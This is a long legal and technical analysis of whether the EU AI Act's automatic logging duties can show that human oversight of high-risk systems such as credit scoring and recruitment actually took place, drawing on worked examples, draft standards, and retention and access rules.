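# Whether the automatic logs required by the EU AI Act can show that human oversight took place

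## What the AI Act requires of logs and of human overseers

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Systems it classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically while they run, and a separate duty requires people to oversee them. The automatic record is the log, and the overseer is the person the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it.

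The logging and oversight duties both matter when somebody disputes a decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan on a system's recommendation, that person may want to know whether anyone at the bank looked at the case, and a supervisory authority may want to know the same about ten thousand cases. The log is the obvious place to look because the system writes it automatically as it runs. But a person can approve an output without examining it, and this nominal review leaves the same entry as a careful one unless someone designed the log to distinguish them. Whether the Act requires such a log depends on the wording of a few articles.

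### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and imposes transparency duties on systems such as chatbots. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate, from the drafting of the proposal, that 85% of systems would face no requirements. The logging and oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which names particular uses within sensitive areas, such as sifting job applications or scoring a person's credit. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Second,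 a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment. These laws cover products such as medical devices and toys. The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers, which are defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that sells a credit-scoring program is a provider, and the bank that runs it is a deployer. Data Protection Report's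 *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that a bank also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on the program or modifies it substantially.

In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Data Protection Report summarises this as the absence of any human-in-the-loop exemption. A deployer therefore cannot avoid the Act's high-risk requirements by having a human reviewer, and those requirements already include having one.

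### The duty to log

Under Article 12(1), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The provider must therefore design the system to be capable of logging. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the resulting logs for at least six months.

The second paragraph narrows down what the system must be able to record. The aim is a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and the events are those relevant to three ends:

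- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose;
- post-market monitoring, the work by which a provider collects experience from systems already in use in order to find out whether they need correcting;
- the deployer's own monitoring of how the system operates.

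All three purposes concern how the system operates. Such a log should help an authority find out why a credit-scoring system began to refuse applicants from one district. But proving that a loan officer read an application is not one of the purposes, and the paragraph names no human action that the log must record. A further paragraph does so for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparison with a database. It requires the log to identify the people who verified the result. The Act has no comparable logging requirement for recruitment, credit or education.

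The wording permits a broader reading, though it hardly requires it. If overseers who approve everything without reading it are themselves a source of risk, then events that reveal their inattention are "relevant" to the first purpose, and a cautious provider would log them. The wording also gives providers more reason to log overrides than confirmations. When an overseer disregards or reverses an output, that override is evidence that the system may have erred, so a provider has a good reason to record it for post-market monitoring. A confirmation provides much less information about the system, but confirmations are the entries in doubt when there is a dispute about oversight.

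### The duty to oversee

Providers and deployers both have duties on human oversight, and Article 14 sets out the provider's. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist despite compliance with the Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, identify them in advance for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

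The fourth paragraph requires that the system enable an overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interpret its output correctly, to decide in any particular situation not to use it or to override its output, to halt it with a stop button or something similar, and to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies.

The same paragraph covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. The Act singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as credit scores and rankings of job applicants typically do. The provider need only supply the system to the deployer in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of the tendency. An on-screen warning might help, but overseers could still click past it. The article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers defer to the machine or to test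 whether they notice its mistakes, so the Act leaves it to others to detect the nominal reviews that automation bias produces.

Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's obligations. Its first paragraph requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Its second requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This standard is stricter than the one the Act now applies to staff in general. Since July 2026, the Act's separate rule on AI literacy has required organisations only to support their employees' learning, not to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. The legislators did not change the requirement for competent overseers.

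The fifth paragraph requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. They must also report serious incidents. Banks and other financial institutions count as meeting the basic monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

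### The missing record of review

Together, these provisions require a provider to build a system that people can oversee and a deployer to appoint suitable people to oversee it. No general clause requires either of them to record that a given review took place. The closest rule in Article 26 requires police to document in the case file each use of a system for after-the-fact biometric identification, but it doesn't require them to record whether anyone checked the result.

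The Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights "prior to deploying" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. Under point (e) of the article's first paragraph, the assessment must describe how the deployer implements human oversight measures in line with the instructions for use. The next paragraph, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces along with point (e), applies the duty to the first use of the system. A bank might write that two trained officers will check every refusal. The description is useful because an authority can later compare the bank's practice with it, but the bank writes it before the officers have checked anything.

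A duty to record reviews could still arise indirectly. If a provider's instructions for use include keeping a note of each review as an oversight measure, Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow it. This is probably the strongest basis for such a duty in the present text, but it depends on what each provider chooses to write, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the measures. Deployers also have reason to keep records to protect themselves. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, a practitioner who prepares deployers for the Act argues that the test will be whether an organisation can show evidence of how it uses, monitors and logs each system. That is sound advice for a company expecting an inspection, but it does not specify what the evidence must contain.

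Official guidance may clarify some of what the Act leaves open. The Commission has a mandate to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on deployers' duties, including Articles 12, 14 and 26. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft of May 2026 dealt only with classification and that guidance on compliance would follow.

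### Four questions about a recorded review

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system recommends refusing an application at 10:14:05. Six seconds later, a loan officer's account registers a click on "confirm", and the bank sends the refusal. The applicant complains, and the bank produces the log as proof that a human reviewed the case. How strong that proof is depends on how well the log shows who the overseer was and whether they acted on this output, examined it, and could have decided otherwise.

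On the first point, the system can record which account was active and how its user logged in. A reader of the log must infer that the officer was the person at the keyboard. That inference is safe if the bank requires a fingerprint or a security key at each session, but weak if colleagues share a password. The log also doesn't show whether the officer had the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires, so checking this takes the bank's personnel files.

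Automatic logs can most easily show whether the officer acted on a particular output, because software can link a click to the identifier of a recommendation and record the time. *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and the changes that users make, which would be enough here. Problems arise mainly when one click confirms fifty recommendations together, since the log will then show fifty actions when the officer took only one.

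A log cannot record what an officer is thinking. It can record behaviour from which one may infer attention, such as whether someone opened the applicant's file, how far they scrolled and how long the page stayed on the screen. These records are better evidence that the officer did not examine the file than that they did. If the file runs to twenty pages and the officer confirmed after six seconds without opening it, the log comes close to proving that they did not examine it. If the page stayed open for ten minutes, the officer may have studied it or may have left the desk. Many systems do not collect even this much information. Typical logs cover system-level events such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*.

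The last question, whether the officer could have decided otherwise, depends partly on the software but mostly on the workplace. The log can show that the screen offered a working "reject" button, but not that the officer had the authority and time to use it, or a manager who would tolerate the delay. Evidence on those points comes from job descriptions, workloads, performance targets and testimony. Past overrides also help, because if the officer reversed three recommendations that month, reversal was at least possible for her. The override rate is the share of outputs that overseers reject or change. A rate of zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the system made no mistakes or that the officer never checked its outputs.

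The bank's log therefore provides good evidence on the second question and tolerable evidence on the first. Its evidence on the third is indirect and, in this example, counts against the bank. It provides very little evidence on the fourth. Yet the last two questions cover most of the substance of Article 14, which calls for an overseer who correctly interprets an output and is free to reject it.

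### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date EU legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26.

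The main reason for the delay was the absence of harmonised standards. These are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the service keeps up to date. A provider designing a log today therefore has the text of Article 12 to follow but no harmonised standard for logging.

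The Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption removes both the duty to log and the duty to assign an overseer. Under the recitals, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the date may keep selling others of unchanged design under the same exemption. A credit-scoring program launched in November 2027 could in principle run for years with neither Article 12 logs nor an Article 26 overseer, although data protection law would still apply.

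The rules are stricter for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline is better read as covering only systems already in use, because it appears in a paragraph about those systems and the date was in the Act before the amendment. On that reading, an Annex III system that an authority first puts into service in 2028 has to comply from the start. The law firm Cooley instead lists the date as a new, extended deadline for public-sector systems in general. A separate rule gives the EU's own large-scale IT systems until the end of 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

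For regulated products, the duties themselves may change, as well as the date they apply. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where EU product law already provides equivalent or higher protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. Articles 12 and 14 are among the provisions it can limit, but Article 26 is not. The makers of some products might therefore face reduced requirements for logging or oversight design, while their customers would still have to assign a competent person to oversight.

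The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct regime. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those for high-risk systems, including logging and design for human oversight. Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over, so a factory could own a press with an AI safety component that keeps logs and lets a person override it, but have no duty under the AI Act to appoint that person.

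## The general logging duty applied to a recruitment system

Article 12(2) describes the events to be logged by the purposes they serve and doesn't list specific entries, so the provider decides what a recruitment system records. Writing out a plausible log shows how much of a human review the log could capture.

Suppose an employer advertises a post for an accountant and 400 people apply. Software from an outside provider ranks them and proposes the top 20 for interview. The recruiter who oversees the software for the employer approves the shortlist, and the software sends invitations to those 20 and rejections to the other 380. Two months later, rejected applicant number 173 complains that nobody read her application, and the employer produces the software's log in response.

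### From CV to shortlist

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how ranking software of this sort works. The software first extracts structured information from the free text of each CV. It then converts the CV and the job description into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content, and scores each applicant by how similar the two vectors are. Some systems use a language model to produce the score directly. The software then sorts the applicants by score and keeps only those at the top, and a human recruiter makes the final decision.

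An early mistake affects what the recruiter sees. If a CV has an unusual layout, the parser may miss an accounting qualification. The recruiter then sees a low score, or doesn't see the applicant because they fell below the cutoff.

Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements for providers into 488 questions for developers. Their questions on Article 12 indicate what people who have to apply the article think it covers.

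### Eight log entries

The table lists eight entries that such a system might log on the day of the shortlist. The third column is a judgement based on the wording of Article 12(2), since no court or authority has yet applied that provision.

| Time | Log entry | Does Article 12(2) plausibly require it? | Which of the four questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Input received: CV of applicant 173, parser version 3.1 | Yes, to trace errors in reading CVs | None |
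| 09:02:14 | Score produced: applicant 173, 0.62, model version 4.2 | Yes, to detect bias and declining accuracy | None |
| 09:31:40 | Shortlist generated: 20 of 400 applicants, cut-off 0.71 | Yes, for the same reasons | None |
| 14:05:52 | Session opened: account "recruiter-07", by password | Doubtful | Who the overseer was |
| 14:06:20 | List displayed: shortlist 58, 20 names | Probably not | Whether they examined the output (weak evidence) |
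| 14:07:02 | Candidate page opened: applicant 12 | Probably not | Whether they examined the output (weak evidence) |
| 14:41:50 | "Approve" clicked: shortlist 58, no changes | Arguably | Whether they acted on this output |
| 14:41:53 | Shortlist released: 20 invitations, 380 rejections | Arguably | None, but it ties the click to its effect |

The software writes an input entry and a score entry for every applicant. The full log for the day has 806 entries, four of which concern the recruiter.

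The entries about inputs, scores and the cut-off have the firmest legal basis. To check whether its system marks down applicants from one linguistic background, a provider needs the scores and the model version that produced them. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the developer records enough about each event that indicates a risk to find the cause later. They suggest keeping a snapshot of the input, the model version, the pipeline steps and the time.

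The provider still has some choice about what to log. The same researchers ask whether a system logs every borderline decision, such as a candidate just below the cut-off, or only unusual patterns across many decisions, and whether the log holds full content or only metadata, such as times and version numbers. With metadata alone, the employer could show that applicant 173's CV arrived but not what it contained. Article 12 calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. This system is meant to score individuals, so a log without individual scores would be hard to defend. A log without the text of the CVs might be acceptable.

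The recruiter's account is a harder case. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework that uses AI agents to look for gaps in companies' compliance with the Act, requires logs to include an operator ID, along with the time, the input reference and the output. This is sensible engineering, but stricter than Article 12(2), which prescribes no fields. Punzi and colleagues include the ID of the user or service that invoked the decision in their list of useful details. In the example, that ID could belong to an automatic job that started the ranking at nine in the morning, rather than to the recruiter, who only approved the result in the afternoon.

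A provider has two possible reasons to log the display of the list and the opening of a candidate's page. One is that inattentive overseers are themselves a risk. The other is that the deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If those instructions require the overseer to open every shortlisted candidate's page before approving, an employer cannot check compliance without a record of which pages its recruiters opened. The entries are then relevant to the deployer's monitoring, one of the three purposes in Article 12(2).

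Developers may not read the article that way unprompted. None of the thirteen questions that Punzi and colleagues derive from the deployer-monitoring purpose deals with whether a recruiter read anything. Twelve deal with suspending the system, notifying authorities and handling serious incidents. The other is about how the developer verifies that each operation follows the instructions, with a screening run and a change of settings as examples.

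Logging the approval itself is easier to justify, because without that record nobody could tell whether the ranking took effect. Almost any recruitment software would store the approval anyway, since the click triggers 400 e-mails. Even so, the provider has less reason to log an approval without changes than an override.

### Two reviews that leave the same log

In one version of the afternoon, the recruiter has already spent two days reading all 400 applications, which also arrived by e-mail, and listing the people she would interview. At 14:06 she opens the system's shortlist and compares it with her own. Applicant 12 is on the system's list but not on hers, so she opens the applicant's page and finds a certificate she had missed. She rereads her notes on several people the system left out, including applicant 173, telephones the head of accounts about two of them, and concludes that the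 shortlist is sound. At 14:41 she approves it.

In the other version, she reads nothing. She opens the list at 14:06, clicks on one name out of curiosity and is called away to a meeting. She returns thirty-four minutes later, sees the list still on the screen and clicks "approve".

All eight entries are identical in the two versions, down to the second. They are good evidence that someone using the account "recruiter-07" approved shortlist 58, but weaker evidence of who that person was, because the account requires only a password. The log's only evidence of whether she examined the output is one opened page and a gap of thirty-five and a half minutes between the display of the list and the approval. During that gap, she made a careful comparison in one version and attended a meeting in the other.

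The words "no changes" are equally ambiguous, because the log does not show whether a recruiter was free to alter the shortlist. The careful recruiter could have altered it but saw no reason to. The other might have had the same freedom, or her manager might have expected her to pass every shortlist on the day it arrived.

A six-second gap, like the one in the bank's log, would be evidence against the employer. The recruiter might still have read the applications beforehand, but the employer would have to prove it from e-mails, notes or other software rather than from the AI system's log.

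The log is worse for the employer than it first appears, because it does not show that anyone looked at the application of applicant 173, who is complaining. The list on the recruiter's screen contained 20 names, not including hers, and no entry shows that the recruiter asked for the other 380. Yet the single approval covered her rejection as well as the 20 invitations. A recruiter can check that all 20 people on a shortlist are suitable without finding out whether the twenty-first candidate was better.

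Punzi and colleagues touch on this problem in two design questions. They suggest that providers describe how the interface makes recruiters aware of information hidden by default, such as candidates pruned from a list. They also ask how recruiters learn that two candidates' scores are too close to separate statistically. A human check is most likely to change the result for applicants just below 0.71, but this interface does not present them to the recruiter.

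Protecting the log against tampering would not help to tell the two afternoons apart, because both versions of the recruiter's log could carry a valid signature. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), which proposes signed records for AI agents that write software, explains that a signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or that its claims are true.

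*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the general legal point that a log may meet the recording duty and still be unable to support a finding about oversight. Extra fields, such as the number of applications opened and the time spent on each, would sometimes distinguish careful reviews from nominal ones, but Article 12(2) does not name these fields.

### What the technical standards would add

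Because the article leaves so much to the provider, technical standards could settle a good deal of what recruitment logs contain. Three are relevant: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging; prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging under the AI Act; and prEN 18229-3, its companion on human oversight. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the two logging texts are meant to work together. The international one supplies the technical foundation, and the European one adapts it to the Act.

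The German standards body DIN sells the full European logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from 90.50 euros and the international one, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from 105.20 euros. The tables of contents and some opening pages are free, but they support only limited conclusions about what a provider would have to do.

#### ISO/IEC 24970

The free sample of the international draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), is the most informative of the three. It groups the events that trigger a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation events include software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring events include unwanted bias and model drift (a gradual change in how a model performs).

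VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes a trigger for human oversight as covering interventions by users or operators. Removing applicant 12 from the shortlist would be an intervention, but approving the list unchanged might not be, so this trigger may not fully supply what the recruitment log lacks.

The free clauses suggest the same conclusion but do not settle it. They list an error, an inference (the model producing an output) and a user override as examples of event types, and annotations and overrides as examples of entries made by hand. Elsewhere the draft says that logs can contain decisions made with a human in the loop, such as approving a transaction. In the language of standards, "can" expresses a possibility, so this passage imposes no requirement.

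The clause on design provides a firmer basis for logging the approval. It requires logging events related to inputs or outputs when "controllers" or system components cause or observe them. Under the draft's definitions, a controller can be an authorised person who monitors the system's output, compares it with what they expected and corrects it if the two differ. A recruiter doing her job properly fits this description reasonably well, so her approval could count as an event that a controller caused. However, the same clause requires the provider to select the relevant events according to risk. A provider that sees little risk in approvals that leave the output unchanged could omit them and still argue that it had followed the standard.

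The draft allows a log entry to identify the overseer but does not require it. An entry can include a source identifier, which may refer to a user, a component or another system. VDE reports that the information to log includes user IDs "where privacy permits". An employer whose works council objects to monitoring individual recruiters might conclude that privacy does not permit logging their IDs.

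Timing matters for the third question because, in many logs, the interval between display and approval is the only evidence of attention. The draft recommends timestamps and requires their precision to suit the type of event and its role in the system. If a provider rounded times to the nearest minute, an approval six seconds after the list was displayed could have the same timestamp as the display, and a reader of the log could not tell it from an approval made after forty seconds.

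The draft's most useful addition may be its requirement that the technical documentation explain and justify, as applicable, the criteria the provider used to decide which events were relevant and which to log. The documentation also has to specify any interaction with human controllers and justify any limits imposed to protect privacy. An authority investigating applicant 173's complaint could therefore find out why the system recorded so little about the recruiter. If the provider had never considered inattentive review as a risk, the gap in the documentation would be evidence against the provider.

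#### The European draft on logging

The May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), cites the international standard as a normative reference, so some or all of that standard's content becomes part of the draft's requirements. Clause 5.3 sets requirements for identifying the events to log, and one of its subclauses is headed "Continual reassessment of events to log". The provider would therefore have reason to reconsider its choice of events after the system went on sale, for example if experience showed that recruiters were approving lists without opening them.

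Clause 5.5 closely follows the purposes in Article 12(2). It has subclauses on events that help to analyse hazardous situations, indicate a potential substantial modification, support post-market monitoring, or help the deployer monitor the system's operation. According to the draft's introduction, the clause links events to the objectives of logging and sets requirements for determining exactly which events to log. This suggests a method for choosing events more than a fixed list.

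Subclause 5.5.6, on the deployer's monitoring, matters most for the recruiter. An employer monitoring its ranking system could want to know whether the software runs properly and how its overseers respond to the rankings. The subclause's heading is broad enough to cover both, but its requirements are in the paid text. The only heading in the table of contents that refers to people who review outputs belongs to the clause on remote biometric identification.

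#### The European draft on human oversight

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the complete table of contents for prEN 18229-3. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and subclauses on the time available to react, on overload and on the review of oversight assignments. The subclauses concern conditions that determine whether an overseer could really have chosen differently, and the recruitment log contains no information about those conditions.

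The draft also has a subclause headed "Testing for automation bias", next to one on awareness of it. Article 14 refers only to awareness. A provider could test for the bias by planting unsuitable candidates in trial shortlists and counting how many the recruiters removed. Good results would be evidence that recruiters using this interface can catch errors, but not that a particular recruiter examined shortlist 58. The published heading does not specify who would run such tests or when.

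The draft covers documentation alongside the selection of oversight measures, alongside the measures that deployers carry out, and in a final clause on instructions for use and technical documentation. Only the part on biometric systems has a heading for documenting the reviews themselves. The clauses on deployers' measures could still contain such a duty, and a recruitment provider should look there first. *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the page for the same draft from the British standards body BSI, describes the draft's main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For an employer that only uses the software, most of the draft's effects would come through the product and the instructions.

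#### Status of the standards and guidelines

None of the three yet gives a provider a presumption of compliance. The international text is the furthest along. Smith reported in June 2026 that it had just reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's standards repository still lists it there in the entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, the format ISO uses for published editions, so it may already be out. The same page labels the European version "FprEN", the prefix for a final draft. The catalogue entry with the free sample lists the European version's forecast publication date as June 2027.

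The public enquiry on the draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026). National bodies comment and vote at this stage. DIN issued the draft oversight standard on 7 August.

Publication alone would not be enough, because the European Commission reviews a finished standard against the Act before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) still carries the label "Not Harmonized".

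Citation would affect disputes about logs because, as the Commission explains, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then show that the product does not comply. If the final logging standard allowed providers to leave unchanged approvals or opened pages out of the logs, a provider that followed it would be in a strong position under Article 12. The employer would gain much less, because a presumption that the software logs what it should is not evidence that a recruiter read the applications.

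The Commission's planned guidelines on Articles 12, 14 and 26 could fill some of these gaps sooner.

### A company that built an Article 12 log

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a small start-up that tried to satisfy the article without waiting for standards. The company makes training and work-support software for industry and employs about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk, but management chose to prepare for the Act anyway.

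The study used insider action research, in which a member of an organisation studies it while taking part in its work. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer. He and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no ties to the company, condensed the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025 eight members of the development team spent a 90-minute workshop discussing how to meet them and ranking the options by impact and effort. The researchers surveyed the participants before and after, and tracked three of the resulting projects over eight weeks.

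Logging was one of the three. Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs, outputs, response times and costs of language-model calls. The work took about 32 person-hours over two days. A configuration problem delayed them on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due. This was a substantial investment for such a small team, though modest compared with the cost of developing a product.

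The developers wanted the log for their own purposes, because customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete. An engineer told the researchers that the team could now trace exactly what had happened. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos present this as a case in which compliance and product quality coincide. The developers' purpose also explains what the log records, since an engineer looking for a fault needs to know what the model received and returned, but has little need for the name of the person who accepted the answer.

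The system did not record that name. It tracked use by customer organisation, not by individual user, so it could not show which overseer had dealt with an output. The researchers describe this as a gap under the special logging rule for biometric systems. That rule does not cover recruitment, so a recruitment provider with the same design might well satisfy Article 12(2). In the example, the entry for 14:05:52 would contain the employer's name instead of "recruiter-07". If the employer had five recruiters, the log could not show which of them had approved shortlist 58.

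Closing the gap would mean changing both how users log in and how the software records events, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn of a possible conflict with data privacy. A provider that discovers the problem after selling to many customers would have to make those changes in every installation, so it is cheaper to decide at the start whether the log should identify people.

The study covers one company, whose products fall outside the high-risk rules, and one of the researchers was responsible for the compliance work he was studying. The 32 hours are therefore a poor guide to how long a recruitment provider would need. The reasons for the missing names are more likely to apply elsewhere, since developers generally need logs for debugging and many business products organise their data by customer.

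The team handled human oversight separately from logging. It thought its existing design, in which users review the AI's work and the software takes no autonomous actions, already met most of Article 14. It planned to start by documenting that design with screenshots and workflow diagrams. An employer could use similar documents for its recruitment software to prove that the recruiter's screen had a button for removing candidates, but not that she had looked at applicant 173.

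## How long deployers keep logs and who can see them

A log is useful in a dispute only if it still exists and someone can obtain it. The Act regulates storage in one sentence for deployers, in Article 26(6), and a similar one for providers, in Article 19. Its rules on access are spread over a dozen articles and give authorities far more access than they give the people affected by a decision.

### The logs a deployer must keep

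Deployers must keep "the logs automatically generated by that high-risk AI system", according to the European Commission's page on Article 26. This duty includes entries that Article 12(2) does not require. The employer therefore has to keep the recruitment software's record of each candidate page the recruiter opened, although the software's provider probably had no obligation to log it.

The words "automatically" and "that" in Article 26(6) limit the six-month retention duty to logs the AI system itself generates automatically. Many employers write up hiring decisions in a separate case-management system. If the recruiter notes there that she reread application 173 and discussed it with the head of accounts, Article 26(6) doesn't require the employer to keep the note, because a person wrote it and different software stored it. The same applies to her emails and her handwritten list of candidates.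 Yet only these records could show whether she reviewed the applications carefully.

Comments entered in the ranking software are harder to classify. The software automatically records that the recruiter entered a comment at 14:30, but she writes the text herself, and the draft international standard on logging treats annotations as manual entries. If a provider sells ranking and case management as one product, it is also unclear where the AI system ends.

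Other rules, such as the provider's instructions for use, may require an employer to keep such notes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with it, but it does not prescribe a note of each review. The IAPP article on deployers' evidence gaps treats documentation of human oversight separately from log retention. A deployer could keep every log for years without having any of the oversight details the article lists, which are the named reviewer, their decision authority, the trigger for intervention and the escalation route.

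Deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act does not define control. Recruitment software often runs on the provider's servers, and the employer sees a dashboard. If only the provider can reach the raw log, Article 19 obliges the provider to keep it, and the employer must keep at most what it can download. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes retention as a shared obligation for this reason. It adds that providers must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs. An employer can therefore check before buying whether it will be able to export them. If it changes provider without exporting the logs, only the former provider may still have the evidence.

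### Six months or longer

Providers and deployers must both keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. This must be at least six months, and some systems will require longer. For a system that ranks job applicants, the better argument is that the period should cover at least the time applicants have to bring a claim, because the system informs decisions they can challenge. An employer might argue instead that the system's purpose ends once somebody has taken the job. No court or authority has yet ruled on this, but the Commission's planned guidelines on deployers' obligations, listed in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, could settle it.

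The Act is much stricter about keeping design documents than logs. Article 18, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires a provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. Five years after a disputed rejection, an authority might be able to read how the provider designed the logging but find no record of anyone approving the rejection.

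Other EU or national law can change the retention period, and Article 26(6) mentions data protection law in particular. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary but sets no fixed period, so it is hard to say when it "provides otherwise". The datenschutz notizen article suggests that companies cite the six-month minimum to justify keeping logs that long. After that, the employer needs its own reason, such as the deadline for legal claims.

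Banks and other financial institutions must maintain the logs as part of the documentation they keep under EU financial services law. The Act doesn't make clear whether that law's retention periods replace the six-month minimum. In practice, a bank's credit-scoring logs should be among the records its supervisor already inspects, and the same supervisor normally enforces the AI Act for these systems.

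A deployer that deletes its logs too early risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Access by authorities

Article 21(2) requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. A provider from outside the EU must empower its representative in the Union to give this access.

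Deployers have no equally specific duty. Article 26(12) requires them to cooperate with the authorities "in any action" taken in relation to the system to implement the Act. Article 74 also extends the EU's general market surveillance regulation to them, which includes powers to demand information and inspect premises. These provisions probably allow an authority to obtain an employer's logs, but where only the employer holds them, that power has to be inferred from general provisions.

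When an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system against all the Act's obligations, including the duty to assign oversight to competent people. With six months of recruitment logs, the authority could work out how many shortlists each recruiter had changed and how long they usually took to approve one, which a rejected applicant could not do alone.

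Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain information through the market surveillance authority. Since the July 2026 amendment, Article 77 has expressly required that authority to request the information from the provider or deployer where necessary. The article covers "any information or documentation", which is broad enough to include logs.

Under the new Article 75a, the Commission's AI Office can order an operator to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Such an order would prevent the routine deletion of logs at six months. The Office supervises certain AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems integrated into very large online platforms. It can issue these orders to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking, so an employer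 that buys its software from an unrelated company is not covered. The Act's articles on national authorities contain no express equivalent.

A later claimant cannot count on getting a copy of the log from an authority that has one. Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidential information and to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose.

### What an affected person can obtain

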